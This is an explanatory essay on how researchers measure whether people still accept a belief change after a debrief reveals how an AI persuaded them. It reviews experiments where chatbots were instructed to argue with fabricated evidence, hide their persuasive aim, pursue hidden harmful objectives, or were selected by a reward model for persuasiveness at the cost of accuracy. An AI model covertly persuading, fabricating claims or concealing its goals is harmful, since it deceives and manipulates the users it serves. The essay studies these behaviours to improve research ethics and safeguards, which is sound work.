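# Asking people whether they still accept a belief change after learning how an AI persuaded them

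## What a post-debrief endorsement rating measures

A post-debrief endorsement rating is a person's answer when asked, after learning how an AI changed their mind, whether they accept the change. In a typical experiment, a person talks with a chatbot about a claim or decision, and researchers measure the person's opinion before and after. The researchers then debrief the participant by explaining the real purpose of the conversation, what instructions the AI had and whether anyone deceived them, before asking the endorsement question. The method draws on the psychology of debriefing and the philosophy of consent, and it shares problems with them that neither field has solved.

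### One participant, from the first rating to the last

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who wrote that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly hidden in aircraft trails) to control behavior. The participant rated their confidence in this claim at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for the claim. It did so with made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99. The researchers then disclosed that the AI had misled the participant, and after GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, the participant's confidence was 10.

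So far the participant has given a baseline rating, talked with the AI, given a second rating, received a debrief and given a third rating. The AI's assigned stance is the side it was told to argue regardless of the evidence. This was a corrective debrief because it rebutted the AI's false claims as well as revealing its purpose. A plain debrief would have revealed only the AI's purpose, leaving the participant to work out which parts of the chemtrail evidence were invented.

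After the debrief, an endorsement study would need to ask the participant at least two questions. One is about endorsement of the belief, meaning whether the participant accepts the new belief or preference. The other is about endorsement of the method, meaning whether they accept how the AI brought the change about. The answers can easily differ. Suppose an AI uses sound figures and a good deal of flattery to win someone over to a new tax. After learning this, the person may still think the tax is fair but resent the flattery. Flattery is an example of a tactic, a particular means of influence used in the dialogue. Other tactics include selective facts and appeals to authority.

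The chemtrails case also shows that the question "Do you accept the change?" is ambiguous. It could refer to the move from 49 to 99, which the participant has already abandoned, or to the overall move from 49 to 10, most of which the debrief caused. The rating is about the change that the dialogue produced, and participants need to know that for their answers to be meaningful.

Even the baseline rating needs care. Every later quantity is a difference from it, so an error in it affects them all. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes the original version of these conspiracy dialogues, in which participants named a theory, elaborated on their evidence for it, and only then rated an AI-written restatement of their account. People who have just laid out the case for a belief may rate it higher than they would have before doing so. The researchers therefore added a condition in which participants give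 the rating first.

### Persuasion, retention and approval

The persuasion effect is the second rating minus the baseline, minus the change in a control group that had no such dialogue. Without adjusting for the control group, the chemtrails participant moved 50 points. Researchers also need a rule for who counts as persuaded. A mover is a participant whose belief shifted towards the AI's side by at least a margin the researchers fixed in advance. Someone who did not move has no change to accept or reject, so their endorsement rating is hard to interpret.

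Retention is the share of the original shift that remains after the debrief, again net of change in a control group:

retention = (third rating − baseline − control change by then) ÷ (second rating − baseline − control change by then)

For the chemtrails participant, without a control group, this gives (10 − 49) ÷ (99 − 49), or −78%. The debrief lowered the participant's belief from 99 to 10, well below its starting point of 49.

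More often, part of the belief change survives the debrief. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, which raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points relative to a group that saw placebo content. Among people who received a standard debrief before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in the placebo group. This suggests that about 59% of the effect remained (8.4/14.3), but the figure is rough because it compares separate groups of people, and the difference between the debriefed and non-debriefed groups was not statistically significant. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance when a belief survives after the evidence that produced it is withdrawn.

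High retention is therefore ambiguous. Participants may have reconsidered the belief and found that they agree with it, or the belief may simply have persisted despite the debrief. Memory research has an example of such persistence. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) recounts an experiment in which interviewers led people to think, falsely, that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. After the debrief, 38% of those who had formed a false memory believed in the ride less but kept remnants of the memory. One of them accepted that the ride had never happened and added, "But I really still have images of the balloon." The experiment shows that people can reject something and still have it in mind, though a remembered image is only loosely comparable to an opinion about a tax.

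Stated approval is the third quantity, and researchers have to ask for it directly. It also may not match the size of the effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) concerns a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done in a personal matter as reasonable and justified. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A researcher who looked only at perceptions would have thought the labels worked.

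Endorsing a belief change is different from consenting to the use of one's data or enjoying the experiment, since a participant can do both and still reject the belief the experiment gave them. Many researchers ask deceived participants to consent again to the use of their data. *Unringing the bell* planted a false childhood memory of being lost in a shopping mall, and no participant withdrew consent when asked again. *Debriefing works* asked for the same renewed consent after showing people fabricated news stories. Participants may also simply have enjoyed taking part. In *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, 464 undergraduates rated their experience of psychology experiments, and those who had been deceived gave more positive ratings than those who had not.

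### Why ask after the debrief

A change of opinion does not show whether the influence behind it was good. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that when people's views on a policy shift after they reflect with an AI's help, they may have weighed competing perspectives, or the AI may have steered them. The researchers were reassured that overall opinion change was no different in the two comparison conditions. That is a sensible check for systematic steering across a group, but it cannot distinguish a participant who changed their mind after careful thought from one who was manipulated.

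Participants asked for their approval before the debrief do not know what they are approving. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone with a question about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The 250 who received no warning moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's objective on a 100-point scale. At that stage, they rated their trust in its good intentions at an average of 5.02 out of 7 and how ethical it was at 4.59. The other 238 used an interface that flagged the agent's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and they gave average ratings of 3.51 for trust and 2.81 for ethics. Both groups faced an agent with the same instructions, so the unwarned group's higher ratings came largely from not knowing about its tactics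 and incentives.

This matters more when approval is used to train the AI. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences among answers, and Smith and colleagues note that this can inadvertently reward agreeable or sycophantic responses. A system rewarded for approval can gain by influencing the people who give it. Approval should be harder to win that way from someone who knows what the system did.

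Some researchers tell participants about the persuasion attempt before the chat instead of afterwards. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group first saw a card that quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue, its persuasive method and its orders to conceal the goal. This disclosure reduced persuasion. Such a card gives people persuasion knowledge, an awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how, while they can still use it to resist. This design is well suited to testing a safeguard but less useful for judging ordinary, unannounced influence, because the warning alters the shift that participants would be judging. A debrief gives people the same knowledge after the shift has happened.

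### The debrief and its two tasks

Psychologists created the debrief to tell participants the truth after experiments that required hiding it, not to collect opinions. The American Psychological Association's rules, as Greenspan and Loftus summarize them, require researchers to explain any deception as soon as possible, take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions, and minimize any harm they learn they have caused.

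The Lancaster Glossary of Child Development's *Debriefing* entry divides debriefing into two tasks. Dehoaxing means convincing participants that the researchers deceived them, and desensitizing means helping them deal with what the study has revealed about themselves. Hopkins (2019), in *Dehoaxing*, defines the first task more strictly, saying it should remedy the consequences of the false information. A debrief can meet the glossary's definition of dehoaxing without meeting Hopkins's. For example, the chemtrails participant might have accepted that the AI lied and still have stayed at 80.

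Desensitizing matters even in a study of opinions, because going from 49 to 99 because of invented evidence is embarrassing. According to the glossary's entry on *Desensitizing*, it does not always succeed, since participants can become aware of unflattering behavior. Embarrassment could distort an endorsement rating in either direction, as participants may disown the change or defend it to save face. Another risk is a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants' guesses about what the researcher wants to hear. Most people can guess which answer sounds right after reading a page explaining that an AI manipulated them.

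A classic debrief aims to return participants to the state they were in before the experiment, which can interfere with measuring whether they want to return to it. If the debrief is so forceful that nobody could keep the new belief, the researcher learns how well the correction works but rather little about what participants would have chosen.

Debriefs also serve to justify the deception to participants and let them withdraw their data, according to a list quoted in Um's *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024). Um denies that any of this amounts to consent, because nobody can consent to a deception that has already taken place. When someone approves of an act only after it has been done to them, their approval is usually called retrospective consent. A rating can record that approval, whatever its moral force.

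### What the rating takes for granted

An endorsement rating is informative only if the debrief is true, the participant understands it and the participant believes it.

A truthful debrief also has to be complete on the points that matter. If the researchers mention the AI's assigned stance but leave out that it withheld every inconvenient fact, participants who endorse their belief change will be approving of a more honest conversation than the one they had. Research ethics does not rule out such omissions. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a 1982 American Psychological Association rule that allowed investigators to delay or withhold information where "scientific or humane values" justified it. A debrief could satisfy that rule and still leave out too much to support an endorsement question.

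It is hard to show that participants have understood what they were told. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reports an experiment in which a computer script excluded some participants from a ball-tossing game. Every participant confirmed a sentence beginning "I fully understand", but this is weak evidence that they had understood, because they could not continue without confirming it.

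Getting participants to believe the debrief may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. They have just learned that the experimenter deceived them, and, as Greenspan and Loftus point out, they may suspect that the debrief is a setup for another deception. In the chemtrails case, the correction came from GPT-4o, the same model that had supplied the fabrications, so a participant who noticed this would have had some reason to doubt it. A low endorsement rating from someone who doubts the debrief may reflect distrust of the researchers more than any view about the AI.

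### Which parts researchers have measured so far

Between them, experiments with AI have covered most of the sequence. Costello and colleagues report belief after the debrief, which measures retention. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked participants to choose again between keeping a book and taking cash once they knew about the sponsored products. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned of an AI assistant's hidden incentive and then rated, from 1 to 7, whether that incentive was morally wrong. This rating measures only their judgment of the motive, and a person could condemn the motive without objecting to the tactics or to where their own belief ended up.

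Smith and colleagues come closest to the full set. Their participants rated a target belief before and after the conversation. They then learned in a partial debrief that the agent had been instructed to manipulate them, and what its goal had been. After that, they rated the advice again, said how far the disclosure had changed their opinion, and judged whether the incentive was morally wrong. Among participants who had received no warning, agreement that the advice was accurate fell from 4.91 to 3.93 out of 7, and agreement with "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" fell from 4.24 to 3.63. The drop in intention to act, about 0.6 points, is smaller than one might have expected after people learned of a harmful hidden agenda.

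That item about acting on the advice is probably the existing measure most similar to endorsement of the belief, but the two are still quite different, since a person can use one harmless suggestion and reject everything the agent was pushing. The question about changed opinions covered the agent "and/or" the information it gave, so a high score might come from someone who now distrusts the agent but has kept the belief. The two groups answered this question similarly, but for different reasons. People who had seen the flags more often wrote that the debrief confirmed a suspicion, while those who had not more often wrote that they learned something new.

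Participants in this experiment did not rate the target belief again after the debrief, so its data can't be used to calculate retention or compare it with what people said they accepted. No published experiment appears to have measured belief, endorsement of the belief and endorsement of the method in the same people after a debrief. The questionnaire that Smith and colleagues used already has a second round of ratings after the debrief, so researchers could fill this gap by adding only a repeat of the 0 to 100 belief slider and two direct questions about acceptance.

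## Deciding what to disclose and when

How people answer an endorsement question depends on what they know when they answer it. A debrief could be a single line revealing that the conversation partner was an AI, or several pages with the AI's instructions, examples of its tactics and a correction of each false claim. Researchers also have to decide whether to disclose this before, during or after the dialogue. Most experiments so far have made the disclosure before the dialogue, so their results don't apply directly to the design of a debrief.

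### What a disclosure can contain

Suppose a participant comes to support a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same rate, after discussing it with a chatbot. Each thing the researchers might reveal gives the participant different information to reason with.

At a minimum, researchers could reveal that the partner was an AI. Participants can then apply what they already believe about AI systems, for example that these systems sometimes make up sources. They still don't know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, or of what.

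Learning that the stance was assigned helps the participant considerably more. The chatbot would have argued for the flat tax whatever the evidence, so its confidence is no sign that the tax is a good idea. It may well have left out the best objections, which the participant can now look for.

A chatbot could argue for a flat tax to win votes for a party or to sell accounting software, so the participant may also want to know its goal and its sponsor. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that EU rules already require political advertisements to name their sponsors, though the rules don't cover chatbots. Disclosing the sponsor is awkward in an experiment because the true sponsor is usually a research team with no stake in tax policy. Participants who learn this lose a reason for distrust that a real campaign would have given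 them, so some of their approval of the belief change may be relief.

Quoting the AI's instructions lets participants see what the researchers asked of it, including the embarrassing parts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was told, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." But instructions only show what the AI was supposed to do. In five of the study's 1,500 conversations, the chatbot declined to campaign and offered a neutral comparison instead, so a debrief based on the instructions would have misdescribed those five.

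A description of the tactics should cover what the AI actually did. If the researchers point to the message in which it flattered the participant, or to a statistic it used selectively, the participant can ask whether that persuaded them.

Finally, researchers can reveal which of the AI's claims were false. Participants could rarely work this out alone, and the other disclosures may not prompt them to try. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told one group that the chatbot would present "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions". This described its method correctly and might well have sounded reassuring. Yet they report that in earlier experiments with the same kind of prompt, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other prompts.

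### Labels that reveal only that the partner is an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing this affects persuasion and whether disclosing more helps. In the last week of July 2026, they asked each of 1,500 UK adults for their view on one of 60 policy issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. Its instructions, the same for everyone, were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to mention that aim.

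The groups differed only in what participants saw before and during the conversation. One group (509 people) saw no disclosure. Before the chat, another group (494) saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and a banner throughout the chat repeated that they were talking to an AI. The remaining 497 saw a longer card that also disclosed the chatbot's aim of changing their opinion, its assigned stance, its method, the order it was given to hide that aim, and the start of its instructions. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

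Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Every group had the persuasive dialogue, so it is impossible to tell how much of these raw increases would have happened without it, but the differences between groups are a fair test of the disclosures.

A statistically nonsignificant difference doesn't show that a label has no effect, since the sample may have been too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely within the limit. The label might still shift persuasion by a point or two, but very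 probably not by more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% misremembered seeing a label. This is plausible for chatbots, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and told them that an expert AI had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave most people new information, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed that by an estimated 0.11 points compared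 with no label. The result seems to be similar in live dialogue. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conspiracy beliefs fell by comparable amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

So people don't seem to discount an argument much because an AI wrote it. A debrief that reveals only the AI's authorship is unlikely to change what participants accept. The exception may be a study that passed its AI off as a person, because participants also learn that they were lied to.

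### Revealing what the AI is trying to do

The longer card reduced persuasion much more. Among people who saw it, support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, roughly half the shift in the other groups. The adjusted difference from the AI-label group was 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues.

These participants also judged the conversation to be more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier, and anger stayed close to the bottom of its scale in every group.

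Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest to measuring endorsement of the campaign's methods with items such as "This is an acceptable campaign approach". After the full disclosure, acceptance was 0.34 points lower on a seven-point scale than in the AI-label group, and support for penalties against the campaign was 0.35 points higher. Relative to how much people's answers vary, the drop in acceptance was about as large as the halving of the persuasion effect (0.24 and 0.25 standard deviations). But most of the acceptance remained, and for someone who started out neutral on the policy, the researchers' model implies an average rating of about 4.5 after the full disclosure, still above the midpoint of 4.

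The main limit of the result is that the card revealed the chatbot's intent, its method and its orders to hide its aim all together. People may have resisted because they knew which side the chatbot was on, or they may have objected only to the orders to hide its aim. Only an experiment that reveals these elements separately could distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, if a debrief reveals everything on one page and endorsement is low, the researcher won't know whether participants objected to the stance, the secrecy or a particular tactic.

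People are also less likely to take in a longer disclosure. Afterwards, 97.8% of participants who saw only the AI label recalled it, but 79.1% of those who saw the longer card recalled that it had disclosed the chatbot's intent, even though they had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds and the banner stayed in view throughout. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure cut persuasion by 6.7 points on average across everyone and, in an unplanned analysis, by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

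### Warnings about bias

A warning can weaken an AI's influence without describing its instructions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the idea that a government budget works like a household's. Each of them discussed a misconception with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the consensus among economists and to stay truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing political side. A stronger version of the warning also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, a founder of the company behind ChatGPT, and showed Democrats a photo of him with Donald Trump and Republicans a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi.

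The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the lighter one by 23%. The share of participants who gave up their misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. Another group read that AI systems have biases that the companies try to correct, without being told the direction of those biases. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion significantly compared with this message. People seem to have reacted specifically to being told that the AI was against their side.

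This experiment is useful for designing debriefs because the warning had little to do with the arguments. Democrats and Republicans each read that the model leaned toward the other party, then everyone talked to a chatbot with the same instructions. Those who resisted more were more likely to remain mistaken by the standards of academic economists. A smaller belief change after a disclosure therefore doesn't mean that people reasoned better.

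A debrief could go wrong in the same way. If it dwells on an unpopular company or sponsor, participants may disown a belief that the evidence supports, and the researcher would record this as a rejection of the AI's influence. It seems best to include a fact about the source only if it bears on whether the arguments were honest or complete. In the flat tax example, the debrief would mention an order to leave out the tax's costs, but it would mention the politics of the company's founder only if they had shaped the instructions.

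### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994, to explain why it helps people to know the AI's aim but not to know that it is an AI. According to the model, people learn over their lives how persuasion works and how to cope with it, but they use this knowledge only when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. They then read more critically, look for gaps and think of counterarguments. A disclosure should therefore make a difference when it reveals an intent people hadn't already noticed, which a label that only names the source may not do.

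Some of the evidence is consistent with this. People who had seen the longer card agreed more with statements such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy", scoring 0.71 points higher than the AI-label group. This was the largest difference in the experiment relative to the spread of answers. The longer-card group also reported more counterarguing. In the chat logs, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who had seen no disclosure.

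This doesn't establish that arguing caused the smaller shift. Participants answered the questions about persuasion and counterarguing after giving their final view on the policy, so some may have inferred from their unchanged opinion that they must have argued back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. They read this as partisans defending their own side. People defending their side may argue more without being any better at spotting a weak argument than people who had no warning.

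Participants who learn how the AI persuaded them only after the dialogue can use only part of that information. Someone who knows the AI's aim during the dialogue can challenge a figure or ask for the other side, whereas someone told afterwards has to remember the arguments, work out which ones mattered and imagine how they would have responded. Showing participants their own transcripts would make this easier, and it should be easy for most researchers because they already have them.

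### Before the dialogue or after it

Disclosure before the dialogue changes how people listen, whereas people told afterwards are being asked to revise something they already think. A researcher therefore can't assume that findings about one will apply to the other.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the aim moved half as far, but that doesn't show that people who learn it afterwards would give back half of their shift. Debriefed participants might keep nearly all of the new belief through belief perseverance, or they might swing back past where they began. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did debrief everyone at the end of the survey, repeating that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, but they didn't ask about the policy again. One more rating at that point would have shown how the 12.6-point shift among 509 people changed once they knew where it came from.

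Warning people in advance does not always protect them, either. In one version of the conspiracy dialogues in *Just the Facts*, 132 participants read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. Their belief fell by 9.1 points on average, compared with 10.9 points in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either (11.9 points). The comparisons could only detect gaps of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the warning could have reduced the AI's effect by a quarter without the researchers noticing. But they put the probability that the AI kept at least half of its effect despite the warning at 97% or more.

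At least two things could explain why this warning did less than the card in the UK experiment. The warning was one sentence in a paragraph that went on to assure people that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Also, people can see the AI's aim from the first message when it argues against their conspiracy theory, so the warning may have told them little they wouldn't soon have found out.

*The Transparency of Denial* (Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff, 1985) compared telling people that feedback is false before they receive it ("briefing") with telling them afterward ("debriefing"). Briefed people still drew on the false feedback, much as debriefed people do. If that carries over to dialogues, knowing about an influence in advance doesn't simply cancel it, and people wouldn't necessarily approve of the 6.3-point shift that remained in the UK experiment.

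The most direct comparison involving AI comes from writing assistants. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about a societal issue while an AI suggested slanted completions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight after they finished.

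This is discouraging for anyone who expects a short debrief to undo an influence. The implications for dialogue are less clear. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as fixed text, so composing with the assistant seems to matter. Perhaps people find it harder to disown a sentence they typed themselves than an argument the AI made in a dialogue. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them, and someone who thinks they weren't influenced has kept the new belief without considering whether to accept the change.

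The timing of disclosure also affects who answers the endorsement question, since only movers have a change to endorse. Suppose 100 people talk to the AI without a warning, 60 become movers, and 36 of those endorse the change after the debrief, a rate of 60%. Another 100 people read the AI's instructions first, 30 become movers, and 24 of those endorse the change, a rate of 80%. The warned group has the higher rate even though fewer of its members endorse a change. Its movers are people the AI persuaded despite the warning, and they had less to learn from the debrief.

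Disclosure during the dialogue changes who is left to ask in the same way, and its effect is difficult to isolate. In the UK experiment, the banner always came with a card beforehand. Smith and colleagues' interface flagged tactics as they occurred, which also changed the conversation people were judging. For a study of ordinary, unannounced influence, the disclosure should come after the second belief rating.

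The disclosure should come soon after the persuasion. A delay might show whether people still accept the change after living with it for a while, but their memory of the arguments fades, and anyone the AI misled stays misled in the meantime, which could be a long time. *Just the Facts* cites a follow-up in which the effect of an AI dialogue on conspiracy beliefs was still present after two months.

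Researchers who want to compare disclosure before and after the chat should use the same text for both and randomly assign people to one of the two timings. Everyone should give a final belief rating after they have both finished the chat and read the disclosure. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the wording, or from one group having learned more than the other.

### Revealing it in stages

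A debrief can reveal information in stages. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 people chat with a companion called Day for an average of about a month. Participants had agreed to talk with an AI that mimics human behavior, but they didn't know that it switched between two strategies: exploring whatever they mentioned in depth, and acting bored and changing the subject. It also kept a psychological profile of each person and set goals for the next conversation.

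The researchers then interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes, disclosing information in stages. Participants first reviewed their own chat history, without any new information, and picked out moments that struck them. Next, they read extracts from other people's chats, and some began to suspect that responses they had taken as personal were part of a pattern. Finally, the researchers showed them the profile, the strategy, the stored memories and the goals.

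Seeing Day's strategy and goals changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought it didn't matter, because people can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. Half reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, and several realized that it had only been following its strategy. Yet 16 of the 22 still credited Day with responding to them, and described those moments as meaningful whether or not the learning was real. Advance disclosure also changes how people listen. One participant would rather not have known, because he would have spent the chats "looking for, like, hooks".

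These interviews were about who controlled the conversation, and Yun and colleagues didn't set out to change a particular belief. Participants also shared their reactions with the people who had built the chatbot, which may have softened some of those reactions. Still, the procedure would adapt well to a persuasion study. If researchers ask participants what they think happened in the conversation before revealing anything, they can see what the debrief changed.

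By asking an endorsement question after each step, a researcher could also see where acceptance drops. If it holds when participants learn the assigned stance but falls when they see the tactics, the tactics probably bothered them. But the order of the steps may itself affect answers, and repeating the question after each disclosure suggests fairly strongly to participants that their answer should change. In a more cautious version, the researcher discloses the steps up to a point chosen at random for each participant, asks the question once, and then discloses the rest. This requires more participants, but none of them has to revise an answer in front of the researcher.

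The table lists the main options. The right choice depends on whether the study examines a safeguard, ordinary influence or exactly what people object to.

| What to disclose | When | What speaks for it | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the partner is an AI | Before or during the dialogue | Mirrors the duty in Article 50 and barely alters the shift | Endorsement still comes from people who don't know the AI's aim |
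| A possible political bias | Before the dialogue | Tests how far persuasion depends on trust in the AI | Dislike of the source with judgment of the arguments |
| Stance, instructions and method | Before the dialogue, with a reminder during it | Tests whether disclosure works as a safeguard | Acceptance of the shift with resistance to it, because fewer people move and they move less far |
| Stance, instructions and method | Straight after the second belief rating | Leaves the dialogue as it was and lets people judge it with full information | Objections to the stance, the secrecy and the tactics with one another |
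| The same items, one step at a time | After the second belief rating, with a question at each step | Shows where acceptance drops | The content of each step with its place in the order and the effect of repeated asking |
| The same items, up to a randomly chosen point | After the second belief rating, with a single question | Separates the steps without repeated asking | Each item with those before it, and it needs a larger sample |
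| Which claims were false, with a rebuttal | After the first round of post-debrief ratings | Corrects participants without disturbing those ratings | The effect of the disclosure with that of the correction, if the ratings come later |

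## Explaining tactics that the AI chose for itself

In some older persuasion experiments, the persuader was a confederate, an actor who followed the researchers' script, so the researchers could quote the script in the debrief. When researchers tell a chatbot only to be persuasive, there is no script, and nobody has a list of the tactics it used. It may flatter one participant and give the next a string of statistics.

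An accurate debrief matters most when participants are asked whether they endorse the method, because they can only judge the tactics they know about. If the debrief describes flattery that never happened, they will be judging something the AI didn't do.

### Where the tactics come from

Researchers know most about a tactic when they named it in the AI's prompt. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 in which 19 models argued for assigned stances on 707 political issues. The participants were 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each persuasive conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. Six each named one strategy, such as storytelling, providing facts and evidence, or moral reframing, which means tying the stance to values the person already holds.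 Another described all six strategies and let the model use any or none of them. The last told the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

Models don't always follow such prompts closely. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than when the same model had the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. A debrief that quoted the prompts would have given the two groups very different accounts of conversations that were almost equally accurate.

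When the prompt names no tactic, the model chooses its own, and it can still persuade people quite well. A prompt that only told the model to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, compared with 10.6 points for the facts-and-evidence prompt, the most effective of the eight. The prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views at length before arguing) did worse than the plain one. When the model chooses its own tactics, the debrief can quote only the instruction to persuade.

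Training can also reinforce a tactic without anyone asking for it or even noticing it, as long as the tactic is common in the replies that worked. This is the hardest case to explain to a participant.

### What training for persuasion reinforces

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, they used a reward model, a separate AI system that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

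Imitation had no detectable effect on persuasion. Selection by the reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3 points. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

A reward model outputs a score but no reason for it, so the researchers had to go back to the conversations and count claims to find out what it had favored. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

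Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion on average, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This is good but not conclusive evidence that dense factual argument persuades people. The researchers randomized the prompts and training methods, but not the number of claims directly, so something else about fact-heavy replies, such as their apparent expertise, could explain part of the effect.

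Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, so a debrief that rebutted all of them would be long.

Telling participants that false claims had persuaded them would still be a mistake. The model instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction, and conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers found some support for the idea that inaccuracy is a byproduct, which would fit a model that runs short of solid facts when it has to produce so many.

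Researchers who use a commercial model also inherit training that they know little about. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training but couldn't see what that training involved. A debrief should therefore name the exact version of the model and say that its developer may have trained it in ways that affected how it argued.

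### Reading the tactics off the transcript

The obvious way to find out what an AI did is to have people read the transcripts and label the tactics. This works only if different readers give the same labels. Researchers usually check with kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If they agree on 70% of replies when chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.4.

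Smith and colleagues built an interface that warned people about an AI agent's tactics during the chat. Two team members independently labeled the tactics in 100 of the agent's replies, and their agreement was only moderate (kappas from .352 to .486). An AI classifier barely agreed with the human labels (.010 to .106). A debrief based on either the human or the AI labels would have told many participants about tactics that another careful reader wouldn't have found.

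The team agreed much more when labeling what participants wrote back to the agent, scoring .82 on a comparable scale. They had revised those categories after a first round of coding, which probably helped. Participants' messages also seem easier to classify. Someone who writes "Provide citations" is plainly asking for evidence, whereas a compliment from the agent could be flattery or politeness.

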